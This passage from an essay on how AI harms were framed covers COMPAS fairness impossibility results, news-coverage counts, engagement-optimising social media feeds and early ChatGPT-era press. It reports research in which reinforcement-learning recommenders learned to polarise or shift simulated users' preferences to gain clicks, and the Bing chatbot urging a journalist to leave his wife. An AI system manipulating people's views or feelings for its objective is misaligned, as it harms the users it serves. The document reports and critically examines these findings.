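It would seem reasonable to ask Northpointe to fix the error rates and keep everything else. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this is impossible as long as the two groups reoffend at different rates. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These percentages are the base rates. For any group, the following equation holds:

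FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, *p* is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false-negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must also differ.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and in both groups the program misses 35% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are correct. In the group with the 51% base rate, 510 people reoffend and the program catches about 332 of them. If those 332 are 60% of the flags, there must be about 221 false alarms among the 490 people who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 45%. In the group with the 39% base rate, the program catches about 254 of 390 reoffenders and produces about 169 false alarms among 610 people, a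 rate of 28%. Nobody has treated the groups differently. The first group's rate is higher because it has more reoffenders to catch, which brings more false alarms, and fewer people who don't reoffend.

One could require equal error rates instead. Suppose that in both groups the program misses 35% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 35% of everyone else. A flag would then be correct about 66% of the time for black defendants and 54% of the time for white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the flag less seriously for a white defendant, which is not what critics of COMPAS wanted.

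Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities rather than flags. They set three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. A score can satisfy all three only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Satisfying them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a judge who estimated probabilities by intuition would face the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict, though people sometimes take the result as a vindication of COMPAS.

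The mathematics also doesn't show how much harm a false positive does, because that depends on what courts do with the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a harsher penalty. The average difference in penalty between two groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in how often they are flagged. If a flag meant ten more weeks in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about two weeks more on average than white defendants (10 × 0.21). If a flag meant a place in a drug treatment programme, the same gap in error rates might count as an advantage.

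The weakest part of both sides' case is how they measured reoffending. Neither the reporters nor the company could observe crimes, only arrests and charges. If police are more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same behaviour, then the 51% is too high relative to the 39%, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups predicts crime less well. Equal predictive value would then be much weaker evidence of fairness. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the table.

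### A mistake in the data

Three years after the article, an economist found a mistake in ProPublica's data set (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). Some people had received their scores less than two years before the records ended. ProPublica removed those who had not reoffended, since it couldn't know whether they would within two years, but kept those who had. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders. Without them, the overall rate of reoffending falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

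| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false-positive rates do not change, because the calculation uses only people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect them. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The gap between the base rates is still about 13 points, so the impossibility result still applies. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap between the groups in how often a flag was correct grows from four points to six.

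The correction weakens the case for the program more than it weakens either side of the argument about race. In the corrected data, 48% of flagged defendants did not reoffend, compared with 39% in the original. Northpointe's analysts had used the faulty data in their rebuttal without noticing the error, as had many academics, for whom the data set had become a standard test case. For three years, people used the data to argue about what fairness means before anyone checked it closely enough to find the error.

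### What the news counts show

The study by Nguyen and Hekman is the most direct evidence of how much AI news was about bias, which the fame of individual cases does not show. They collected 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021: 1,249 from the *Guardian*, 701 from *Gizmodo*, 694 from *Wired* and 454 from the *New York Times*. The number of AI articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then began to fall.

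Coverage of regulation grew much faster. Nguyen and Hekman counted 2 articles in their "A.I. & Governance" group in 2012 and 84 in 2019. AI coverage as a whole almost certainly grew less than 42-fold, so governance must have become a bigger share of AI news.

They also counted how many articles mentioned each of four "data risks".

| Data risk | Articles | Share of all 3,098 articles | Share of the 294 governance articles |
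|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | 931 | 30% | 69% |
| Surveillance | 756 | 24% | 60% |
| Cyber-crime and cyber-war | 621 | 20% | 15% |
| Information disorder (such as fake news) | 279 | 9% | 14% |

Bias was the most frequent of the four, appearing in 204 of the 294 governance articles. In 2015, by contrast, the best-known proposals were a treaty on weapons and research on keeping AI systems beneficial.

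However, the word list had no terms for extinction or loss of control. Nguyen and Hekman conclude that bias "stands out as the most frequently mentioned risk", but this is true only among the four risks they looked for. An article about a superintelligence that wipes out humanity would have counted as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned one of those four, such as privacy. The list also omitted job loss, although "Automation of Labour" was one of the 14 topic groups.

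Some of the bias figures are probably too high. Of the 110 articles about AI weapons, 61 (55%) were counted as mentioning data bias, a larger share than in articles about healthcare or business. One signal for bias was the word "discrimination", which lawyers and generals also use for a weapon's ability to tell soldiers from civilians. Racially skewed targeting could still explain some of the 61. The 60% figure for surveillance in governance articles is also partly a product of the method, since "facial", "recognition" and "privacy" were among the ten words that defined the group.

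The paper also contains an arithmetic error. It reports that 1,761 articles, or 54.9% of the total, mention at least one of the four risks, but 54.9% of 3,098 is 1,701. Whichever figure is right, a little over half of the articles mentioned a risk.

Human coders got a different ranking in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), which sampled 399 articles published in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. The coders had a category for "embedded bias", but the three risks they found most often were the shortcomings of the technology, job loss and privacy. Bias was also not among the five risks that articles discussed most specifically, which is surprising for a subject with so many concrete cases.

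Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Chuan and colleagues used human coders instead of a word list, and they drew on general newspapers, while nearly half of the articles in the other study came from technology outlets. They also stopped collecting about a month before the Amazon story, so their sample includes nothing from 2019. Most of their articles came from the *New York Times*, but the exact number is unclear because the printed totals for the five papers add up to 2,211, while the text gives 2,485.

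They did find a sudden rise in articles that touched on ethics, from 8.1% in 2017 (roughly 10 of 123) to 26.8% in 2018 (roughly 38 of 142). Sampling chance can't explain a rise that large. But their ethics category was much broader than bias. It covered privacy and misuse, and even included an article about using AI against the illegal wildlife trade. Most of the articles raised an ethical question only in passing.

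Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, covered the longest period, 1985 to 2020. They used software to sort 10,089 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* into topics, and read 1,039 of them to identify frames. They found ten, from "Gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein's monster", and none is about bias. Their "Ethics" frame was most noticeable in articles about the military, often in connection with autonomous weapons.

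The two newspapers may have covered bias even though Cools and colleagues have no separate frame for it. Their frames mostly describe how favorably the technology is presented, and a story about a program that misjudges women could count as "Shortcoming", "Ethics" or "Conflict". The other two studies had a category for bias before the counting began, whereas Cools and colleagues derived their categories from 35 years of articles, and for most of that period hardly anyone wrote about bias. A frame that became common only in the last four or five years could easily be absorbed into the broader ones.

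### Whether bias replaced the earlier fears

The evidence suggests that news outlets added coverage of algorithmic bias to their coverage of earlier fears. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles about threats from AI reached a record in 2018, the same year that coverage of ethics jumped. Each article could have several topics, so both could rise together. Over the whole period, threats were the main topic of 34 articles and ethics the main topic of 25. Similarly, in the CSET study, the share of articles using the killer-robots frame fell while their number held up.

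Articles about robots also remained common. The largest of the 14 groups in Nguyen and Hekman was "Robots in Culture", which includes science fiction and general discussion of robots in society. It had 691 articles, more than twice as many as governance.

Bias may have replaced the older fears within the narrower area of news coverage about regulation. The 69% figure makes this plausible, but nobody counted how many of those 294 articles also mentioned loss of control, so the claim remains a guess. Advocates of the two concerns later argued over which one was taking attention from the other.

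### Bias in 2025 and 2026

All three collections end by May 2021, before ChatGPT, so they can't show how much of current AI news is about bias. A new count would also have to account for a change in how the word "bias" is used. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be free of what it calls ideological bias. A keyword search for "bias" now finds both complaints that chatbots lean left and complaints that hiring software rejects women, and the two often come from political opponents.

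The algorithmic bias frame has had more lasting success in law than the killer robots frame, which has not yet led to a treaty. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers who use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects each group. If it picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. Chouldechova calls this measure statistical parity, and it differs from both of the COMPAS tests. She thinks it suits hiring but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

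The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training data for possible biases, although the EU has since delayed those requirements. A ban that took effect in February 2025 is more relevant to COMPAS. It forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but a score that also uses a person's criminal record might still be legal.

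In the United States, by contrast, the federal government told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal term for practices that harm one group more than another, regardless of intent. Most of the famous bias cases are of this kind. At Amazon, for example, nobody set out to reject women. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed its start the following year. Private lawsuits continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide case against Workday, whose software screens job applications for thousands of employers. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

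## 2016 to 2021: social media that optimises for engagement

Social media feeds reached billions of people who, unlike most of the people judged by software in the bias cases, had chosen to use it. Critics of the feeds had a different complaint, which was that the ranking software did its job well, but the job was to keep people clicking, watching and coming back. This practice is called engagement optimisation, and the software behind it is a recommender system, or recommender, of the kind that also suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon. In AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that recommenders probably shape people's online experience more than any other type of AI.

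### How a recommender works

A recommender starts by collecting candidate posts. On Facebook these came mainly from friends and from pages that the user followed, whereas TikTok relies much less on whom the user follows. For each candidate, a model that has learned from past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

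score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reshare × chance of a reshare) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, as Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. He explains that companies also want revenue and contented users, but those goals don't help software decide what to show one person at one moment. Engagement does help, because the user either reacts to a post or doesn't, and the system can learn from every case. The order matters a good deal because users don't see every post. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

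Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a comment 15. It also asks users about each post, and counts "I want more posts like this" as 1, indifference as 0 and "I want fewer" as −1. These figures are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Chance of a comment | Score | Average survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rant about the other party | 8% | 6% | 6% | 1.28 | −0.2 |
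| Friend's hiking photographs | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Guide to fixing a leaking tap | 15% | 4% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.6 |

The rant ranks first in the feed even though it came last in the survey. Few people like it, but those who react tend to argue, and the platform gives an argument the same weight as 15 likes. If all three reactions had a weight of 1, the photographs would rank first with a score of 0.32, and the other two posts would tie at 0.20.

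Suppose the user replies to the rant, "Please stop posting this." The system records a comment. If that comment raises the predicted chance of a comment on the next rant from 6% to 8%, that rant will score 1.58. People also adapt their posts to what spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research showing that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

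### From filter bubbles to the Facebook Files

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the first well-known complaint about personalised feeds in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He argued that software that shows people more of what they already like would cut them off from other views. The idea became much more popular in 2016, when many commentators struggled to explain the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. Pariser's complaint was about narrowness, but a feed can make people angry by showing them opposing views.

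YouTube became the main example of a harmful target, although the company had chosen it to fix an earlier problem. Until 2012 its recommender maximised clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and sexualised preview images. The company then switched to watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video. ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that clicks immediately fell by nearly 20%, partly because viewers stayed with videos for longer. In 2012 YouTube reported just over 4 billion hours of viewing a month, or about 130 million a day. Executives then set a goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, when optimistic forecasts expected 400 million. YouTube announced that it had reached a billion in an early 2017 post, *You know what’s cool?*.

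In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept suggesting more extreme versions of whatever she watched. Videos of Trump rallies led to videos of white supremacists, videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. In her view, the software had no politics and recommended these videos because people keep watching if the next one goes a little further. YouTube has since changed its measures. Fortune (2019) reported that it was adding a metric called "quality watch time", and noted that even people find it hard to say which videos are good. More recently, a YouTube director told PPC Land that the aim was long-term user value, with no single metric.

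Facebook's best-known change came in January 2018, when it began to favour "Meaningful Social Interactions", a weighted average of likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, said that this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed two months later. The *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that a political consultancy had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, but it also collected their friends' data, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. The consultancy wanted to match political advertisements to voters' personalities. There is little good evidence that this changed how anybody voted.

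In September 2020 Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former tech company employees describe how the platforms hold people's attention. In its acted scenes, one actor plays three versions of the ranking software, which watch a teenage boy from a control room and choose what will bring him back to his phone. One interviewee says that people picture the Terminator when they think of dangerous AI and miss the AI that already runs today's world. The scenes are effective, but they portray a ranking formula as a person with intentions, much as the *Terminator* films did with superintelligence.

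A year later the *Wall Street Journal* published the Facebook Files, a series of articles about internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. According to the newspaper, the 2018 formula gave one point for a like, five for a plain reshare and thirty for a substantial comment. Facebook's own researchers had warned that the formula rewarded outrage, and political parties in Europe had told the company that they were posting more attacks because of it. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before the company existed.

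The best-known line from the files was about Instagram, which Facebook owned: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all girls. The harm may also have little to do with ranking, since a girl could compare herself with her friends' photographs whatever order they appeared in.

### Targeting and the objective

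The Cambridge Analytica scandal was mainly about consent and privacy, though newspapers often treated it and engagement-based ranking as one scandal about "the algorithm". Somebody had taken people's data and used it to choose which advertisements they saw. Facebook could have protected everyone's data and still put rants at the top of the feed, and a campaign can aim advertisements at anxious voters on a site that shows posts in chronological order.

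Complaints about privacy and complaints about the software's objective call for different remedies. The usual remedies for privacy complaints are consent rules and fines, such as the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay the American authorities in 2019. The complaint about the objective requires a change in what the software maximises. One remedy can easily be mistaken for the other. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. A feed that showed every user the most-commented posts in the country would seem to comply and would still maximise engagement.

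### Stuart Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had helped make "Slaughterbots", connected social media with the older worry about machines out of control. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that software can maximise clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people to make them more predictable, because predictable users click more reliably on what they are offered. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software would push users towards extremes. He lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences and calls the result "not bad for a few lines of code". According to the New Statesman (2021), he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures.

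The social media case is Bostrom's paperclip story with a real company, clicks in place of paperclips, and a machine that isn't especially intelligent. Russell concludes that a more capable machine with an objective chosen just as carelessly would do more damage.

The argument includes the modest claim that clicks are a poor measure of what people value, which the invented example above illustrates. It also includes the bolder claim that the software learned to change people's minds because doing so brought in more clicks.

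Whether maximising clicks leads software to change a user's tastes depends on how far ahead the software optimises. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the moderate articles she sees. She has a 40% chance of clicking on her first angry article, but seeing it changes her tastes so that she clicks on 60% of later ones. Ten moderate articles would produce an average of 5 clicks, and ten angry ones would produce 5.8 (0.4 + 9 × 0.6). Software that maximises only the next click would therefore show her a moderate article first, while software that maximises total clicks over all ten would start with an angry one.

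In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues write that most recommenders were traditionally short-sighted, but that platforms increasingly optimise for long-term engagement. Platforms often do this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. Such systems have an incentive to shift people's preferences, but the researchers write that how much this happens in practice "has yet to be measured". This is a large concession by Russell, who had already blamed such software for a resurgence of fascism.

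Simulations support the logic of the argument. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a standard reinforcement-learning program to recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them early so that its later recommendations would succeed more often. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-sighted recommender drove users' preferences to a single point, and the short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. Software with no incentive to change people may therefore still change them. But the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change their minds, so the results don't show how easily real people change theirs.

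Data from real platforms would not easily settle the question either. If a man clicks on more and more extreme videos, the software may have found a taste he already had, it may have changed his taste, or his taste may have changed for other reasons. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that these explanations are hard to tell apart when the software keeps learning from its users. It is also unclear whether people with extreme views are easier to predict, or whether the difference is big enough for software to exploit. Software can get clicks much more easily by showing people what they already like.

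Another objection is that the companies were in control of these systems. YouTube's executives chose watch time, Facebook's chose to count comments heavily, and both companies later changed their formulas. On this view, the problem is a business that earns money from attention, and competition law or a tax on advertising might do more good than research on AI objectives. I find this persuasive about who was responsible, but Russell's point about objectives still stands, since Facebook's managers seem to have expected the 2018 formula to have quite different effects from the ones it had.

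Some people who worry about advanced AI have treated recommenders as practice for harder problems. Vendrov and Nixon argue that making recommenders serve people's real interests would teach researchers skills they will need later. They think the most serious objection is that the problem isn't neglected, because companies have commercial reasons to solve it anyway.

### What audits found

Audits of YouTube have mostly found that it recommends extremist content less often than the radicalisation story suggests. Haroon and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts to follow its recommendations. The share from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels grew as the accounts went deeper, but never exceeded 2.5%. More than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020.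 Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to those channels or arrived through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to non-subscribers.

These studies can't show that YouTube's recommendations were harmless from 2016 to 2018. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, so later audits examined a different system. Subscriptions also aren't fully independent of recommendations, because people may subscribe to a channel after YouTube recommends it.

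There is better evidence that engagement ranking favours anger. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

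| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers want such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Whether readers want such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

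The evidence supports Russell's modest claim for political tweets, which users valued less when Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected them. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study measured only how people felt immediately after reading.

Ranking by what users say they want has its own drawback, because people may sincerely want a feed that contains hostility towards their opponents but not towards their own side. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by the users' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

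Other researchers have asked users about their values instead of individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives to various values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, presents ranking by stated preferences as a promising way to complement engagement ranking, which is more realistic than replacing it.

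### What experiments found

Testing whether a social media feed changes people requires an experiment, because an audit can only show what the feed contains, such as angry posts. Researchers have run several large experiments on real users.

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments on the platforms' feeds during the 2020 American election and published the results in 2023. In one, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform, some participants saw posts in chronological order and the rest kept the normal ranking. Other experiments removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues worked without X's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its ranked feed or its newest-first feed for about seven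 weeks.

Two other teams used browser extensions to reorder the posts that people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, had a language model find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or undemocratic attitudes. They moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, including some that promoted compassionate or curious posts and one that inserted reliable news.

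| Experiment | Users and length | Effect on feelings towards the parties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, newest-first feed | Over 20,000 per platform, three months | None detected | Less time on the platforms |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965, seven weeks | None detected | Switching the ranking on moved opinions 0.12 SD towards conservative positions; switching it off did nothing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, one week after a three-day baseline | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | No significant change in engagement |
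| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Slightly worse reported experience; small, mixed changes in time spent |

The degrees are on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree effect with the long-term growth of hostility between American parties, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, the new rankings undid about two and a half years of growth. Their full index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 SD, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes they tested, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. I would put little weight on this result alone, but Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size with a different method.

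Gauthier and colleagues give a reason to doubt the common reading of Meta's null results, that the ranking is harmless. Among users who had been on the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic ranking followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People keep following these accounts after they turn the ranking off, so an experiment that turns it off may detect no effect. The explanation is plausible, but only about a quarter of the participants had been using the newest-first feed, and because they had opted out of the default, they may have reacted differently from everyone else. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ranking tested in its experiments differed somewhat from its usual one.

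The companies seem to lose little from the new ranking. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. This weakens the popular idea that platforms must choose between profit and civility, at least for changes this mild. The researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers and could not test what would happen if everyone who posts adapted to the new ranking, so a platform that made the change itself might see larger effects.

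These experiments show that a feed can change opinions or feelings a little, but none of them tests Russell's bold claim that software learned to do so in order to make people predictable.

### Whether people count this as a danger of AI

The counts of AI news from these years are a poor measure of how common this framing was. Imbrie and colleagues had no frame for engagement optimisation. Nguyen and Hekman's search missed articles about "the algorithm" that never mentioned AI, and their collection ended a few months before the Facebook Files appeared.

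Surveys suggest that many people didn't think of recommenders as AI. When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, majorities said virtual assistants and driverless cars used AI, but only a minority said so of Netflix and Amazon recommendations. In December 2022, 64% of Americans in a Pew Research Center quiz correctly picked product recommendations as the example of AI in online shopping. Awareness may have grown in between, but the quiz was multiple choice, which makes guessing easier.

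YouGov asked 2,177 American adults about social media and AI separately between 18 February and 1 March 2026.

| | Positive effect on society | Negative effect on society | Positive effect on own life | Negative effect on own life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 26% | 53% | 35% | 30% |
| AI | 29% | 43% | 30% | 26% |

More people thought social media had harmed society than thought AI had, even after several years of news about chatbots. People viewed social media's effect on themselves more favourably than its effect on society. Large majorities were also concerned about technology's effect on children's development (79%), radicalisation and extremism (75%) and political polarisation (74%), which were the main complaints of the Facebook Files era. But those questions asked about technology in general, so the answers don't show whether people blamed feeds, chatbots or something else.

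Listing social media and AI as separate items may have encouraged people to treat them as separate. Somebody who thinks Instagram's ranking harmed her daughter would probably have counted that under social media. The 43% for AI therefore may not include everyone who worries about engagement optimisation, and adding it to the 53% would count many people twice. A pollster could test this by describing a feed that ranks posts to keep people watching and asking whether it is an example of AI. People who complain that chatbots flatter them to keep them talking are less likely to need telling that their complaint is about AI.

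## 2021 to 2023: coverage before and after ChatGPT

In the year before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three leading American newspapers published fewer articles about AI than in 2019, and hardly any of those articles mentioned extinction. Six months after the release, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

### The low point

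*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from the *Wall Street Journal*, 60 from the *New York Times* and 48 from the *Washington Post*. Each article had to have AI as a main subject and mention it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand, with high agreement.

Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Much of this gap comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half of the sample and was by far the most favourable. In the other two newspapers combined, costs dominated in 50 of 108 articles and benefits in 37. If the three newspapers were weighted equally, the figures would be 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

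| Cost of AI | Share of the 208 articles |
|---|---|
| Shortcomings of the technology | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance or privacy | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
| Unforeseen risk, or a "run-away train" | 9% |
| Mass job loss | 2% (five articles) |

Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The "run-away train" category, with about 19 articles, is the closest to loss of control, but its name suggests that it also covered unforeseen risks of any kind. Almost no writers used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of what people can), and those who did tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

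The most common complaint was that AI didn't work well enough, which had also been the typical complaint in the late 1980s. In July 2021, for example, the *New York Times* described IBM's Watson, a program that had once won a television quiz, as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris".

A debate in June 2022 previewed the arguments to come. After Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Christine Emba wrote in the *Washington Post* that people might have "spawned something we cannot govern". Two days later, in the same newspaper, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, urged journalists not to be fooled by systems that seem magical.

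The sample covers only one year and three newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge that the *Times* and the *Post* may be more critical than other outlets, and tabloid readers may have seen more about killer machines.

### ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot

*How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in Columbia Journalism Review by researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that online coverage picked up in January and February 2023, not immediately after ChatGPT's release. Around then, BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT to make content, Microsoft built a related chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Business channels covered the chatbots more than general cable news did, so much of the early coverage was probably about competition between companies.

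The most famous story of that winter was about the Bing chatbot. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a long conversation in which it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The story is both funny and unsettling, and according to a Microsoft executive, it became one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

Some journalists were already writing about extinction. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (1 March 2023) objects to a *Time* cover story warning that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity. It argues that people who exaggerate what AI can do also create false fears about it.

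Roe and Perkins (2023), in "What they're not telling you about ChatGPT", collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023. There were five times as many in May as in January. Roe and Perkins placed 37% of the headlines in a category called "impending danger" and 26% in one for explanations of what AI is. The danger category was broad, since it included both a headline about robots taking people's jobs and one in which Elon Musk warned of "annihilation".

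### Two letters, a resignation and a summit

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised both 2015 letters, also organised the first big public appeal after ChatGPT, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They said they did not want to pause AI development in general. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter itself.

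The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the press began reporting on it about a week later, when it had more than 1,000 signatures. The institute's website now lists 31,810 signatures. The institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has 134,015.

Headlines about the open letter often put Musk first. The South African news site Daily Maverick reprinted it as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), although Musk is not an AI researcher. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led instead with its founder, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, in its announcement *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Musk's name attracted readers, but it also gave them a reason to be suspicious, because he was soon reported to be backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

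On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, had left Google and said that part of him regretted his life's work.

News reports of the interview emphasised different dangers. Fortune (2023) focused on Hinton's regret and his fear that "bad actors" would misuse the technology. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) mentioned convincing hoaxes and the need to make sure that scientists can control AI before they expand it. Another outlet's headline said that AI could kill humans and that there might be no way to stop it. Readers' impressions of what worried Hinton might therefore have depended on which report they saw. On Twitter, Hinton objected to the impression that he had left Google in order to criticise it. He wrote that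 he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

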